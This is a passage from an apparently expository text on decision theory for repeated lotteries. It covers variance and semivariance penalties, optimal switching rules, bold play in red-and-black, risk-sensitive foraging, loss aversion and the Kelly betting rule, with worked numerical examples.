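When one lottery has both the highest mean and the lowest variance, always choosing it is asymptotically optimal if u increases with x and is concave in y (Theorem 2). The value approaches the average of u(μ, y), where μ is the lottery's mean and y is normal with mean zero and the lottery's variance.

Even this can fail over a short horizon. A lottery that pays 1.47 nine times in ten and −5.20 otherwise has a higher mean (0.80) and a lower variance (4) than the third lottery above. But with the same semivariance penalty of 0.1, the new lottery is worth 0.44 for a single round and the third is worth 0.704, because almost all the new lottery's variance comes from its rare loss. As the number of rounds grows, the order reverses, and the values per round approach 0.60 for the new lottery and 0.52 for the third.

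When the lottery with the higher mean also has the higher variance, the answer depends on risk attitude. Chen and colleagues measure this with −½uᵧᵧ/uₓ, which has the same form as r but uses the person's utility function instead of the best value v. Theorem 3 covers two lotteries with means μ₁ > μ₂ and variances σ₁² > σ₂². If u is smooth and increases with x, then always choosing the first is asymptotically optimal when

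−½uᵧᵧ/uₓ ≤ (μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁² − σ₂²) for every x and y.

If the inequality goes the other way for every x and y, always choosing the second is asymptotically optimal.

The proof shows that the value of always choosing the first lottery solves the limit equation. From any starting position, this value is an average of u over the positions where the person might end up. The inequality holds at all those positions, so it also holds for the average. The first lottery therefore gives the maximum in the limit equation at every moment, and no switching policy can do better.

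If −½uᵧᵧ/uₓ is the same number, α, everywhere, one of the two inequalities must hold. The person should then specialize, and needs only to compare α with the ratio on the right. Chen and colleagues explain that only a risk attitude that changes with past results could give someone a reason to switch between rounds, because the lotteries don't change and the approaching end of the horizon stops mattering in the limit. A constant α rules out such a change in risk attitude.

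The simplest example is u(x, y) = x − αy². The cross terms in the square average zero, because each deviation has a mean of zero whatever happened before, so the expected value is the average over rounds of

μ − ασ²

for the lotteries chosen. The person can maximize this one round at a time. Specializing is therefore exactly optimal for every number of rounds, and the border for the example lotteries is α = 0.057. At α = 0.1, the bold lottery is worth 0.1 per round and the cautious one 0.475. The result depends on measuring deviations from conditional means. A penalty on the ordinary variance of the total behaves differently and can lead to plans that the person later abandons.

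Chen and colleagues also give an exponential function of a weighted average of x and y as an example of constant α. This function grows too fast to meet the conditions of Theorem 1. But if the lotteries have bounded payoffs, the earlier induction for exponential utility gives the same conclusion, because each round again contributes a separate factor.

For the website choosing between two ads, the mean payoffs differ by half a cent per visitor, and the border is at α = 0.133 when payoffs are in dollars. A site with that α would treat a standard deviation of about $200 on a million visitors as being as bad as losing more than $5,000. Few sites are that risk-averse, so the mean-variance model also implies that almost any site should always show the riskier ad.

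The headline example shows a flaw in the mean-variance model. For the headlines with click rates of 12% and 10%, the border is at α = 1.28. Above it, the model recommends always showing the 10% headline, although the 12% headline is more likely to reach any given number of clicks. This happens because the penalty y² treats clicks above the expected number as being as bad as clicks below it.

### Penalizing only bad deviations

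Semivariance, unlike variance, does not penalize results above the average. Chen and colleagues cite Harry Markowitz's 1959 argument that investors worry more about results below the average than about variance in general. Their utility function is u(x, y) = x − αy² when y is negative and x otherwise. As the number of rounds grows, the utility of always choosing one lottery approaches μ − ασ²/2, because half of a normal distribution's variance comes from each side of its mean.

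The person's attitude to risk now depends on their past results. If they are far ahead, they are unlikely to end up behind, so they have almost no reason to avoid extra variance. If they are far behind, they will probably stay behind, so they have nearly as much reason to avoid extra variance as they do under the mean-variance model.

Theorem 3 gives three thresholds for the weight α. With the example lotteries, they are:

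- (μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁² − σ₂²) = **0.057**. Always bold is asymptotically optimal up to this weight.
- 4(μ₁ − μ₂)/[3(σ₁² − σ₂²)] = **0.076**. Always bold is not asymptotically optimal above this weight.
- 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/[σ₂(σ₁ − σ₂)] = **0.8**. Always cautious is not asymptotically optimal below this weight.

The person must therefore use both lotteries between 0.076 and 0.8. The theorem does not establish whether always bold is still best between 0.057 and 0.076, or whether always cautious is best above 0.8.

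At α = 0.1, always playing bold is worth 1 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.55 in the limit, and always playing cautious is worth 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4875. A simple policy does better than both. It plays bold for half the rounds, then switches to cautious if y is negative and stays with bold otherwise.

This policy has a mean of 1 in the first half. In the second half, the person is equally likely to play either lottery, so the mean is 0.75. The overall mean is 0.875.

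The penalty depends on the position at halfway. The bold lottery has then contributed a deviation A, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 4.5:

- **Behind at halfway.** The cautious lottery adds only 0.125 to the variance over the remaining rounds, so the average of y² at the end is 4.5 + 0.125 = 4.625. This happens half the time and adds at most 2.3125 to the semivariance. It adds slightly less in fact, because a few of these people end up ahead.
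- **Ahead at halfway.** The second half brings another deviation, B, with the same distribution as A. The person pays a penalty only if B is negative and larger in size than A. The pair (A, B) then lies in one eighth of the plane, between the angles −π/2 and −π/4. In polar coordinates, the contribution is (4.5/π) × ∫(1 + sin 2θ)dθ = 4.5 × (1/4 − 1/2π) = 0.409.

The semivariance is at most 2.3125 + 0.409 = 2.72, so the policy is worth at least 0.875 − 0.272 = 0.603.

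Switching more often does not necessarily help. Suppose the person plays bold whenever y is at least zero and cautious whenever it is negative. The bold lottery moves y quickly and the cautious one moves it slowly, so y soon falls below zero and then takes a long time to get back. In the limit, the share of time ahead is 0.5/(3 + 0.5), or one seventh, so the average payoff is 0.571. The semivariance is 0.214, and the policy is worth 0.571 − 0.021 = 0.55, exactly the same as always playing bold.

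Chen and colleagues use policies like this one to derive the two higher thresholds. The immediate switcher does better than always cautious at every weight below 0.8, but better than always bold only at weights above 0.1. To lower the 0.1 threshold, they replace the cautious lottery with a redundant one that lies between it and the bold one. By Theorem 1, adding this lottery cannot change V, so any policy that uses it still gives a lower bound on what the original two can achieve. As the redundant lottery gets closer to the bold one, the threshold falls to 0.076. These thresholds show where these particular policies beat staying with one lottery, and other policies might do so over a wider range.

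### The best switching rule

Solving the limit equation for the example lotteries settles the ranges Theorem 3 leaves open. With a semivariance penalty, v is x plus a function of y and the share s of rounds left. Doubling y and quadrupling s multiplies both the penalty and the future gains by four, so the border between the two lotteries has the form y = −c√s for some constant c.

Let N be a standard normal variable. Above the border, where the person plays bold, the solution is

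v = x + s − A × E[min(0, y + 3√s N)²].

This has the same form as the value of always playing bold, but with a constant A in place of α, because the person can still turn cautious later. Below the border, the solution is

v = x + 0.5s − α(y² + 0.25s) + B × E[max(0, y + 0.5√s N)²].

The last term, with another constant B, allows for the chance of getting ahead. At the border, the two formulas must have the same slope in y, and r must equal 0.057 on both sides. These conditions reduce to

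h(2c) / h(−c/3) = 0.686 / (2α − 0.114),

where h is the normal density divided by the probability of a higher value. The left side rises from zero to infinity as c increases, so there is exactly one border for every α above 0.057. A person with such a weight should always be ready to use both lotteries.

For a finite horizon, the rule is easier to use without the scaling. Let D be the running sum of deviations and k the number of rounds left. The table shows the best rule in the limit and its value per round.

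| α | Always bold | Always cautious | Best policy | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.775 | always bold |
| 0.07 | 0.685 | 0.491 | 0.702 | bold unless D is below −3.3√k |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.488 | 0.643 | bold unless D is below −1.75√k |
| 0.3 | −0.35 | 0.463 | 0.512 | bold unless D is below −0.20√k |
| 1 | −3.5 | 0.375 | 0.394 | cautious unless D is above 0.45√k |

Switching is also better at a weight of 0.07, which is in the gap between 0.057 and 0.076. Someone far enough behind will almost certainly stay behind, so the penalty per unit of variance is nearly the full 0.07, which outweighs the bold lottery's extra mean. At a weight of 1, above the third threshold, always choosing the cautious lottery is still not quite best, because someone who has been lucky can choose the bold lottery in some rounds near the end without much risk of finishing behind.

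With a hundred rounds to play and α = 0.1, the person starts with the bold lottery. With 50 rounds left, they switch to the cautious lottery if their deviations total less than about −12. If they have played only the bold lottery so far, that takes at least five more losses than wins. With 25 rounds left, the threshold is about −8.7. They can go back to the bold lottery, but only if their results improve, because the threshold rises towards zero as the rounds run out.

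Backward induction shows that the limit is already a good guide for this criterion after a few rounds. Take two rounds at α = 0.1, starting with bold. After a win, D is 3. A second bold round can at worst bring it back to zero, so it is worth its full mean of 1. After a loss, D is −3, and the last round is worth −0.8 with the bold lottery and −0.425 with the cautious one, counting the penalty on the final deviation. The person therefore turns cautious only after a loss, and the two rounds together are worth

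1 + ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.425 = 1.2875,

or 0.644 per round. The best values for three and four rounds are 0.638 and 0.646 per round, close to the limit of 0.643. The rule itself is less exact. With three rounds left and D = −3, it narrowly recommends bold, but backward induction recommends cautious.

Replacing variance with semivariance changes the kind of policy that is best in this problem. At a weight of 0.1, a person who penalizes variance should always be cautious, while one who penalizes semivariance should start bold and turn cautious only after enough bad luck. Chen and colleagues note that, by some accounts, the same replacement makes little difference to the theory of asset markets.

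### Penalizing the mere fact of being behind

Some people may care whether they end up behind but not by how much. Then u(x, y) = x − α when y is negative and u(x, y) = x otherwise. Always choosing one lottery leaves the person behind half the time in the limit, whatever its variance. Always bold is therefore worth 1 − α/2 and always cautious is worth 0.5 − α/2, so always cautious is never best.

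This penalty reverses the switching pattern. A person who is slightly ahead chooses the cautious lottery to protect the lead. A person who is behind would lose only a little on the average by falling further, and chooses the bold lottery because it has both a higher mean and a better chance of catching up.

If the person follows this rule in every round, y moves slowly when it is positive and quickly when it is negative, so they are ahead six sevenths of the time. They earn 0.571 per round on average and have a one-in-seven chance of finishing behind. The rule is worth 0.571 − α/7, which is more than the 1 − α/2 for always bold when α is above 1.2. At α = 2, the rule is worth 0.286, compared with 0 for always bold and −0.5 for always cautious.

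The threshold of 1.2, which Theorem 3 also gives, is again sufficient but not necessary. At α = 1, a person could play bold for nine tenths of the rounds and then switch to cautious only if they are ahead. Compared with always playing bold, this lowers the average payoff by 0.025 and reduces the chance of finishing behind from 50% to 45.8%. The policy is worth 0.517, against 0.5 for always bold.

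A similar policy works for any positive α. If the person waits to decide until a small share s of the rounds remains, protecting a lead costs 0.25s but reduces the chance of finishing behind by about 0.13√s. Because √s shrinks more slowly than s, even a tiny penalty justifies protecting the lead when s is small enough. Always bold is therefore never asymptotically optimal under this criterion, although its disadvantage is small when α is small.

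The utility function jumps at y = 0, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it directly. Chen and colleagues say that a standard approximation by continuous functions extends the theorem to such cases. (They call the semivariance function discontinuous, but it is continuous, so they presumably mean this one.) Exact ties slow the approach to the limit. After 100 bold rounds, the chance of being behind is 46%, not the limiting 50%, because there is an 8% chance of exactly 50 wins.

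The formula also hides how the penalty depends on the horizon. Contrary to what Chen and colleagues say, removing the divisors n and √n can change the ranking of policies under this penalty, though not under variance or semivariance. Multiplying x − α by n turns the penalty into nα, so α = 2 means giving up 200 units of total payoff to avoid finishing behind after 100 rounds, and 20,000 units to avoid finishing behind after 10,000 rounds. A fixed penalty on the total would matter less and less per round as the horizon grew.

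### Aiming for a particular average

A person may also need to switch because they don't always want a higher average. Suppose u(x, y) = φ(x) + αy. The expected value of y is zero under every policy, so only the average payoff x matters. By the law of large numbers, x approaches the average of the means of the lotteries chosen, and the variances don't matter in the limit. The person can move x toward any value between 0.5 and 1 by choosing how often to play bold.

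Let x* be the value in this range where φ is highest, and let λ be the share of bold rounds that gives it, so that

x* = λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂.

Theorem 3 shows that a counting rule that ignores the payoffs is asymptotically optimal. The person plays bold in the first round, and afterwards whenever bold's share of the rounds so far is at most λ.

For example, suppose φ(x) = −(x − 0.8)², so the ideal average is 0.8 and λ is 0.6. The first ten choices are bold, cautious, bold, cautious, bold, bold, cautious, bold, cautious and bold. The person plays bold six times in ten, and the value of the policy approaches zero, the highest possible. The value of always playing bold approaches −0.04, and the value of always playing cautious approaches −0.09.

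Specializing is asymptotically optimal only if φ is as high at one of the two means as anywhere between them. If φ rises with the average, the person should always play bold, however strongly φ curves. A concave φ would make them risk-averse about a single round, but the average over a long enough series is almost certain, so almost no risk remains.

The counting rule may need many rounds to do better than always cautious. With a target of 0.8, its expected squared miss after n rounds is about 5.5/n, because the average still varies around its mean. For always cautious, the expected squared miss is 0.09 + 0.25/n. Over ten rounds, these are 0.55 and 0.115, so always cautious is much better, even though its mean differs from the target. The counting rule does better only after about 58 rounds.

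## Reaching a target and avoiding losses against a reference point

A person who owes money may need at least a certain sum and have little use for more. Such a person maximizes the probability of finishing at or above that target. This is the same as maximizing expected utility when utility is 1 at or above the target and 0 below it, so backward induction works as before, although this step function is neither concave nor smooth.

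### Three rounds with a target of 3

Suppose a person starts from 0 and needs a total of at least 3 after three rounds, choosing the bold or cautious lottery in each. Always choosing bold reaches the target with two or three wins, which happens half the time, while always choosing cautious requires three wins, which happens one time in eight.

The best policy succeeds five times in eight. One version starts with bold. After a win, the person has 4 and plays cautious twice, which cannot take them back below the target. After a loss, they have −2 and play bold twice more, which succeeds if they win both times. Always playing bold fails when a win is followed by two losses. This policy avoids that failure, which adds an eighth to the chance of success.

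The table gives the best choice and the chance of success for each amount still needed.

| Still needed | 1 round left | 2 rounds left | 3 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cautious, 1 | cautious, 1 | cautious, 1 |
| 1 | either, 1/2 | either, 3/4 | cautious, 7/8 |
| 2 | bold, 1/2 | bold, 3/4 | either, 3/4 |
| 3 | bold, 1/2 | either, 1/2 | either, 5/8 |
| 4 | bold, 1/2 | either, 1/2 | bold, 5/8 |
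| 5 | hopeless, 0 | either, 1/4 | bold, 1/2 |
| 6 | hopeless, 0 | bold, 1/4 | bold, 1/2 |

Ties are common because a step function has only two values and the lotteries have few payoffs. The first choice is also a tie. Starting with the cautious lottery leaves the person needing 2 or 3 with two rounds left. The chances of reaching the target are then 3/4 and 1/2 respectively, which again average 5/8.

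Two first choices can give the same chance of success but different average totals. If the person breaks ties by average total, they should start with bold, which allows an average of 2.625, compared with at most 2.375 after starting with cautious. Always playing bold has a higher average than either, 3, but a lower chance of success.

The criterion depends only on whether the person reaches the target. A total of 2 is as bad as −6, and someone who can no longer reach the target has no reason to avoid further losses. The criterion fits a debt with a fixed penalty for default much better than ordinary saving.

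For longer horizons, the normal approximation shows when variance helps. Suppose the person needs r more over k rounds and commits to a lottery with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their chance of success is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable is below

(kμ − r) / (σ√k).

A larger σ lowers a person's chance of reaching the target if they expect to earn more than they need, and raises it if they expect to earn less. The same person can therefore avoid variance in the first case and seek it in the second.

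### Bold play when the odds are bad

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who chooses how much to stake on each bet. In the game called red and black, the gambler wins the stake with probability w and loses it otherwise, and plays until reaching a goal or running out of money. Each stake is a lottery with known odds, but the number of bets isn't fixed in advance, and the gambler can't stake more than they have.

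Shepp (2009) retells the story that goes with the problem, in which the mafia will kill the gambler unless they repay a debt. Dubins and Savage proved that when the game is unfavorable or fair, no strategy gives a better chance than bold play. The gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. (The name has nothing to do with the bold lottery.)

An even-money bet at American roulette wins with probability 9/19, or about 0.474. A gambler with 20 units who wants 40 can stake all 20 at once and succeed with that probability.

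For bets of one unit, let h(i) be the chance of reaching 40 before 0 when the gambler has i units. After one bet they have one more or one fewer, so

h(i) = (9/19) h(i + 1) + (10/19) h(i − 1).

This rearranges to

h(i + 1) − h(i) = (10/9) × [h(i) − h(i − 1)].

Each extra unit therefore adds 10/9 times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it. With h(0) = 0 and h(40) = 1, adding up the steps gives

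h(20) = [(10/9)²⁰ − 1] / [(10/9)⁴⁰ − 1] = 1 / [1 + (10/9)²⁰] = 0.108.

The gambler loses on average 1/19 of every unit staked. Since they finish with either 40 or 0, their chance of success satisfies

40 × chance = 20 − (average total staked) / 19.

Maximizing the chance of reaching the target is the same as minimizing the average total staked. Betting everything at once stakes 20 units, while betting one unit at a time stakes about 298 on average. For the same reason, the weaker player in Sørensen's game, described earlier, gained by doubling the stakes.

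Random Services points out that under bold play only the ratio of the fortune to the target matters. A gambler trying to double 200 units still has a 0.474 chance of succeeding by betting the full amount at once. With unit bets, the chance falls to about one in 1.4 billion.

This accounting makes it plausible that bold play is best but does not prove it. To prove it, one calculates the chance of success under bold play from every fortune and checks that no other first stake, followed by bold play, does better. For instance, a gambler with 20 units could stake 10 first, leaving 30 units after a win or 10 after a loss. Bold play then succeeds with probability 0.723 from 30 units and 0.224 from 10. Weighted by the chances of winning and losing the first bet, the average is 0.461, below the 0.474 from bold play at the start. If no single change helps from any fortune, backward induction rules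 out improvement from any finite number of changes, and a limiting argument covers plans with infinitely many.

Bold play is optimal, but Shepp notes that other strategies can do equally well. A gambler with 15 units who wants 40 can stake all 15, or stake only 5 and play boldly afterwards. Both plans reach 40 with probability 0.342.

The theorem assumes that the casino offers only one kind of bet. If winning pays r times the stake, bold play means staking the whole fortune or the shortfall divided by r, whichever is smaller. On a single roulette number, r is 35 and the chance of winning is 1/38. A gambler trying to double 20 units first stakes 20/35 of a unit, then slightly more after each loss. If the casino accepts such stakes, the gambler succeeds with a chance of about 0.48, a little better than with one even-money bet of all 20 units. Both bets have the same average loss per unit staked,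 but the gambler who bets on a number often wins before staking the full 20 units.

Chen et al. report in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* that bold play remains optimal for unfavorable even-money bets when the target rises with inflation.

### Small stakes when the odds are good

When the game favors the gambler, playing for longer helps. *Two new models for the two-person red-and-black game* credits Sheldon Ross (not the Ross of *Adding Risks*) with proving that staking one unit at a time is then optimal if stakes and fortunes are whole numbers.

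If the chance of winning each bet is 10/19 instead of 9/19, a single bet of 20 units has a 0.526 chance of doubling the money. Betting one unit at a time raises that chance to 0.892, and betting half a unit at a time raises it to 0.985. *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* shows that if the casino accepts arbitrarily small bets, the best chance of reaching the target is 1 from any positive fortune.

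Small bets help because the average gain outgrows the random variation, as in Samuelson's series, but they take time. In the favorable game, too, a gambler betting one unit at a time needs an average of 298 bets to either double 20 units or lose them all. A gambler with only three rounds left cannot double 20 units this way, however good the odds.

A person with a target and a deadline has to compare what they need with what they can earn in the time that remains, so a favorable lottery alone doesn't justify small stakes or low variance. In the example with a target of 3, neither lottery loses money on average, but a person who needs 4 with one round left must still play bold. In a fair game with no time limit, every strategy that always ends at 0 or the goal has the same chance of reaching the goal, equal to the starting fortune divided by the goal.

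### Animals that need enough food

Biologists have applied the same reasoning to animals choosing where to feed. Stephens (1981), in *The Logic of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences*, considers a forager that must collect enough energy by nightfall to survive. It should prefer a variable food source if the average intake from its sources is below what it needs, and a steady one if the average is above.

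Suppose a bird has ten feeding visits left before dark. One source gives 2 seeds every time, and the other gives 0 or 4 with equal chances. If the bird needs 24 seeds to survive, it will certainly fail with the steady source, but it has a 38% chance with the variable one, which must yield seeds on at least six visits. If it needs only 16 seeds, it will certainly survive with the steady source and has an 83% chance with the variable one.

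*An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1980), by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam, reported this pattern in yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American birds. Juncos whose expected intake was below their daily need tended to choose variable rewards, and those with enough food tended to choose constant ones. Caraco and colleagues later changed the birds' energy needs by changing the temperature. The juncos preferred the variable option in the cold and the constant one when it was warmer. *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, describes a similar switch in plants whose roots were divided between soil with variable nutrients and soil with constant nutrients. The plants grew more roots in the variable soil when the average supply was poor, and more in the constant soil when it was rich.

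The wider evidence is less favorable to the energy rule. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed experiments on many species in *Risky Theories* (1996) and found that animals were usually averse or indifferent to variation in the amount of food but strongly preferred variation in the delay before receiving it. The rule does not predict this difference. The way animals perceive and remember amounts and times may explain it better.

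The rule also depends on a sharp threshold. An animal that can survive one night on too little food, with some harm to its health, does not have step utility. An animal that can switch between food sources during the day also need not commit to either one. The junco results are good evidence that need can affect attitudes to variance, but much weaker evidence that most animals maximize their chance of reaching a daily target.

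### Loss aversion over many rounds

Most people care how large a loss is, but may become less sensitive to each additional unit. Prospect theory represents this with a utility function that is concave above a reference point and convex below it. In *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2023), Chen and colleagues study repeated choice by someone with such a utility function.

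They assume that all the lotteries have the same mean, so the choice concerns only risk. The running example fits this assumption if both payoffs of the bold lottery are lowered by 0.5, to 3.5 and −2.5. Its mean is then 0.5, the same as the cautious lottery's, and its standard deviation is still 3, compared with 0.5 for the cautious one.

Let y be the scaled sum of deviations from the long-horizon problem, now measured from the reference point. Because the means are equal, the limit equation simplifies to

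vₜ + maxₖ[½σₖ²vᵧᵧ] = 0.

The expression inside the brackets is proportional to the variance. The person should choose the lottery with the largest variance where the best value v is convex in y (vᵧᵧ > 0), and the one with the smallest variance where v is concave. Lotteries with variances in between never raise the limiting value.

Under the resulting policy, a person chooses high-variance lotteries when behind the reference point and low-variance lotteries when ahead, as they do under the fixed penalty for finishing behind. A person who is behind soon gets another chance to cross the reference point, but may also fall much further behind.

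Write H for the largest standard deviation and L for the smallest. Starting at the reference point, the person finishes ahead with a chance of H/(H + L) in the limit, and the limiting value of this policy is

V = [H × E u(L|N|) + L × E u(−H|N|)] / (H + L),

where N is a standard normal variable and u(0) is the utility of the reference point. The first term covers finishing ahead, which is likely but brings small gains. The second covers finishing behind, which is less likely but brings large losses.

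The border between the two choices does not fall exactly at the reference point for every function of this shape. It does so if a gain of z has utility g(z) and a loss of z has utility

u(−z) = −(H/L) × g(Lz/H).

The two sides then have the same slope at the reference point, but away from that point a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. With H = 3, L = 0.5 and g(z) = 1 − exp(−z), a gain of 1 is worth 0.63 and a loss of 1 is worth −0.92, while a gain of 6 is worth 1.00 and a loss of 6 is worth −3.79. If losses instead weighed the same as equal gains, the person should sometimes keep choosing the high-variance option when slightly ahead.

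With this matched utility function, the two terms in the value formula cancel, so a series that starts at the reference point is worth exactly 0. This also makes other starting points easy to value, because as soon as the person reaches the reference point, the rest of the series is worth 0. Extend g to negative numbers by setting g(−z) = −g(z). Someone who starts a distance b ahead has a value of E g(b + LN), and someone who starts b behind has a value of

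−(H/L) × E g(Lb/H + LN).

For the example lotteries over 100 rounds, starting 30 units behind the reference total corresponds to b = 3.

| Starting position | Always high variance | Always low variance | Switch at the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the reference point | −0.524 | −0.039 | 0 |
| 30 units behind | −2.095 | −2.348 | −1.994 |

Which single lottery is better depends on the starting position, but the switching policy is better than always choosing either lottery from both starting positions. At the reference point, switching adds only 0.039 to the value of always choosing the low-variance lottery, so the extra attention it requires may not be worth much to this person.

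Switching matters more for someone who cares only about finishing at or above the reference point. As with the fixed penalty, switching raises their chance in the limit from 50% to six sevenths, or 86%. If they start b behind, their best chance is

2 × P(N > b/H) × H/(H + L).

The first two factors give the chance of reaching the target at some point, and the last gives the chance of then being at or above it at the end. Their product is 27% for a person 30 units behind with 100 rounds to go. Always choosing high variance gives 16%, and always choosing low variance gives almost no chance.

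Three rounds are too few to approach these limits. Backward induction shows that a person who starts exactly on target has at best a 62.5% chance over three rounds of these lotteries, well below 86%. The step function makes small differences in the possible totals matter, which they did not in the semivariance example.

### Landing inside an interval

Sometimes too much is as bad as too little. Chen, Feng and Zhang (2022), in *Strategy-Driven Limit Theorems Associated Bandit Problems*, reverse the previous assumptions and study two lotteries with the same variance but different means. The person wants a summary of the payoffs to fall between a and b. That summary is

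T = (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n + [(Z₁ − m₁) + … + (Zₙ − mₙ)]/(σ√n),

where Zᵢ is the payoff in round i, mᵢ is the mean of the lottery chosen for it, and σ is the common standard deviation.

The rule steers T towards the middle of the interval. Before each round, the person projects the final value of T as the part built up so far plus the share of rounds left times the midpoint of the two means. If this projection is at or below the middle of the interval, they choose the lottery with the higher mean. Otherwise they choose the one with the lower mean.

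Let M and m be the higher and lower means. When the middle of the interval is at or above the midpoint of the means, the limiting chance of success is

Φ(M − a) − exp[−(M − m)(b − a)/2] × Φ(M − b),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Chen, Feng and Zhang prove that, in the limit, no other policy has a better chance. The same rule is optimal for any continuous reward that falls symmetrically as T moves away from the middle of the interval and levels off far from it.

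For example, let the means be 1 and −1, the variance 1 and the interval −0.5 to 0.5. The rule has a 68% chance of landing inside the interval, compared with 38% for alternating between the lotteries regardless of payoffs and 24% for always choosing the same one. A person who wants to avoid the interval should follow the rule with the two lotteries swapped, which reduces the chance of landing inside to 13%.

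T is an unusual quantity to want to control, and a person who cares about the actual average payoff can do much better. Suppose one lottery pays 2 or 0 and the other pays 0 or −2, all with equal chances, which gives the same means and variance as above. If the person plays the first when their total is 0 and the second when it is 2, the total is always 0 or 2, so their average payoff after 100 rounds is certain to be 0 or 0.02.

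Steering is less effective for T because T's second part subtracts the mean of whichever lottery the person chose. A higher mean raises only the first part, and the increase is at most about as large as the random variation in the second part. The paper mainly uses T in a statistical test of which lottery has the higher mean, when a player knows the two means but not which lottery has which. That purpose helps explain T's form, but gives little reason to adopt T as a measure of a person's welfare.

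### Opposite responses to a loss

A person who penalizes semivariance chooses lower variance after enough bad results, while a loss-averse person who is behind chooses higher variance. Both dislike losses, but they differ in how much worse they consider a further loss to be.

A person who has lost 2 on the bold lottery has one round left, and their reference point is a total of 0. The original bold lottery would bring their total to 2 or −4, and the cautious one would bring it to −1 or −2.

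First suppose they value a policy at its average total minus 0.3 times the average squared shortfall below 0. The bold lottery is worth −1 − 0.3 × 8 = −3.4 and the cautious one is worth −1.5 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −2.25, so they should choose the cautious one. Squaring the shortfall heavily penalizes the possible fall from −2 to −4.

Now suppose a gain of z is worth √z and a loss of z is worth −2√z. The bold lottery is worth ½ × √2 − ½ × 4 = −1.29, while the cautious one is worth −½ × 2 − ½ × 2√2 = −2.41, so this person should choose the bold one. For them, falling from −2 to −4 is less bad than falling from 0 to −2, and the bold lottery gives them a chance to recover completely.

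The limit equation gives the same contrast over many rounds. When the lotteries have equal means, however, a person who penalizes semivariance has no reason to switch, because their utility is concave or linear at every point and low variance is therefore always asymptotically optimal. A loss-averse person with the same lotteries still switches, because their utility is convex below the reference point, which makes variance valuable there.

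"Avoid losses" is therefore too vague to guide the choice of a policy. Someone who would have to sell first their car and then their home has good reason to treat each further loss as worse than the last, and to become cautious when behind. But a debtor who will default whether they are short by 2 or by 4, and whose creditors can take nothing more, has good reason to treat further losses as less serious and to take more risk when behind.

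## Stakes that grow with wealth, and avoiding ruin

When payoffs multiply wealth, a loss also shrinks every later payoff. In the proportional version of the running example, the bold lottery raises wealth by 40% or cuts it by 20%, while the cautious one raises it by 10% or leaves it unchanged. The bold lottery gains 10% per round on average but typically only 5.8%, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.12 over two rounds. Each round now adds a random amount to the logarithm of wealth, as it did before to wealth itself.

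In many such settings, a person can also choose how much to stake, and each share of wealth they might stake is a separate lottery. The main example here is an even-chance bet that pays twice the stake, so someone who stakes 10 wins 20 or loses 10. Samuelson's lunchtime bet is the same bet with a fixed stake of 100, and the original bold lottery is the same bet with a fixed stake of 2.

### The Kelly rule

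Staking everything in every round of this bet gives the highest average wealth. After ten rounds, a person who does this has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having multiplied their wealth by 59,049, and otherwise has nothing. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, this risk of ruin led John Kelly to propose in 1956 maximizing the long-run growth rate instead.

If a person stakes the share f of their wealth each time, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. By the law of large numbers, the average change in the logarithm of wealth per round approaches

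g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f).

Maximizing this means maximizing the product (1 + 2f)(1 − f) = 1 + f − 2f², which is highest at f = 25%. A win then multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75, for a typical growth of 6.1% per round. At f = 50%, a win doubles wealth and a loss halves it, so typical growth is zero. Above 50%, wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is favorable.

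For a bet that gains b per unit staked with probability p and otherwise loses a, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, give the Kelly share as

[pb − (1 − p)a] / (ab).

If a losing bet costs the whole stake, this share equals p − (1 − p)/b, so it is always below the chance of winning, as *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes. For example, a person following the Kelly rule always stakes less than half of their wealth on a bet with an even chance of winning, however much it pays.

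The table shows the results of 100 rounds for someone who starts with 1.

| Share staked | Typical growth per round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of finishing below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | 4.5% | 361 | 81 | 0.6% |
| 25% (Kelly) | 6.1% | 130,000 | 361 | 4.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 4.9 billion | 1 | 46% |
| 100% | total loss | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | nearly 100% |

### What the rule guarantees

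With probability 1, a Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead of anyone who always stakes a different share, and stays ahead. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, also describe an advantage in speed. The number of rounds needed to reach a distant goal is roughly the logarithm of the goal, divided by the growth rate, so the Kelly bettor, who has the highest growth rate, gets there soonest. Multiplying wealth by a million takes about 235 rounds at a stake of 25% and about 314 at 12.1%.

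The other advantage holds for any number of rounds. If someone else bets on the same coin tosses, the average ratio of their wealth to the Kelly bettor's is never above 1, whatever policy they use. No policy therefore has more than a 50% chance of finishing with at least twice the Kelly bettor's wealth. Staking everything in the first round and following Kelly afterwards reaches this limit, because it gives twice the Kelly bettor's wealth after a win and nothing after a loss.

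None of this protects the bettor from large losses. At the Kelly stake, the average of 1 divided by the wealth factor is ½ × (1/1.5 + 1/0.75) = 1. The average of 1/wealth therefore stays at its starting value, even if the bettor stops as soon as they have lost at least half their money. If they stop, they have between 37.5% and 50% of their starting wealth. If they never lose half, 1/wealth goes to zero. To keep the average constant, the chance of ever losing at least half must also be between 37.5% and 50%.

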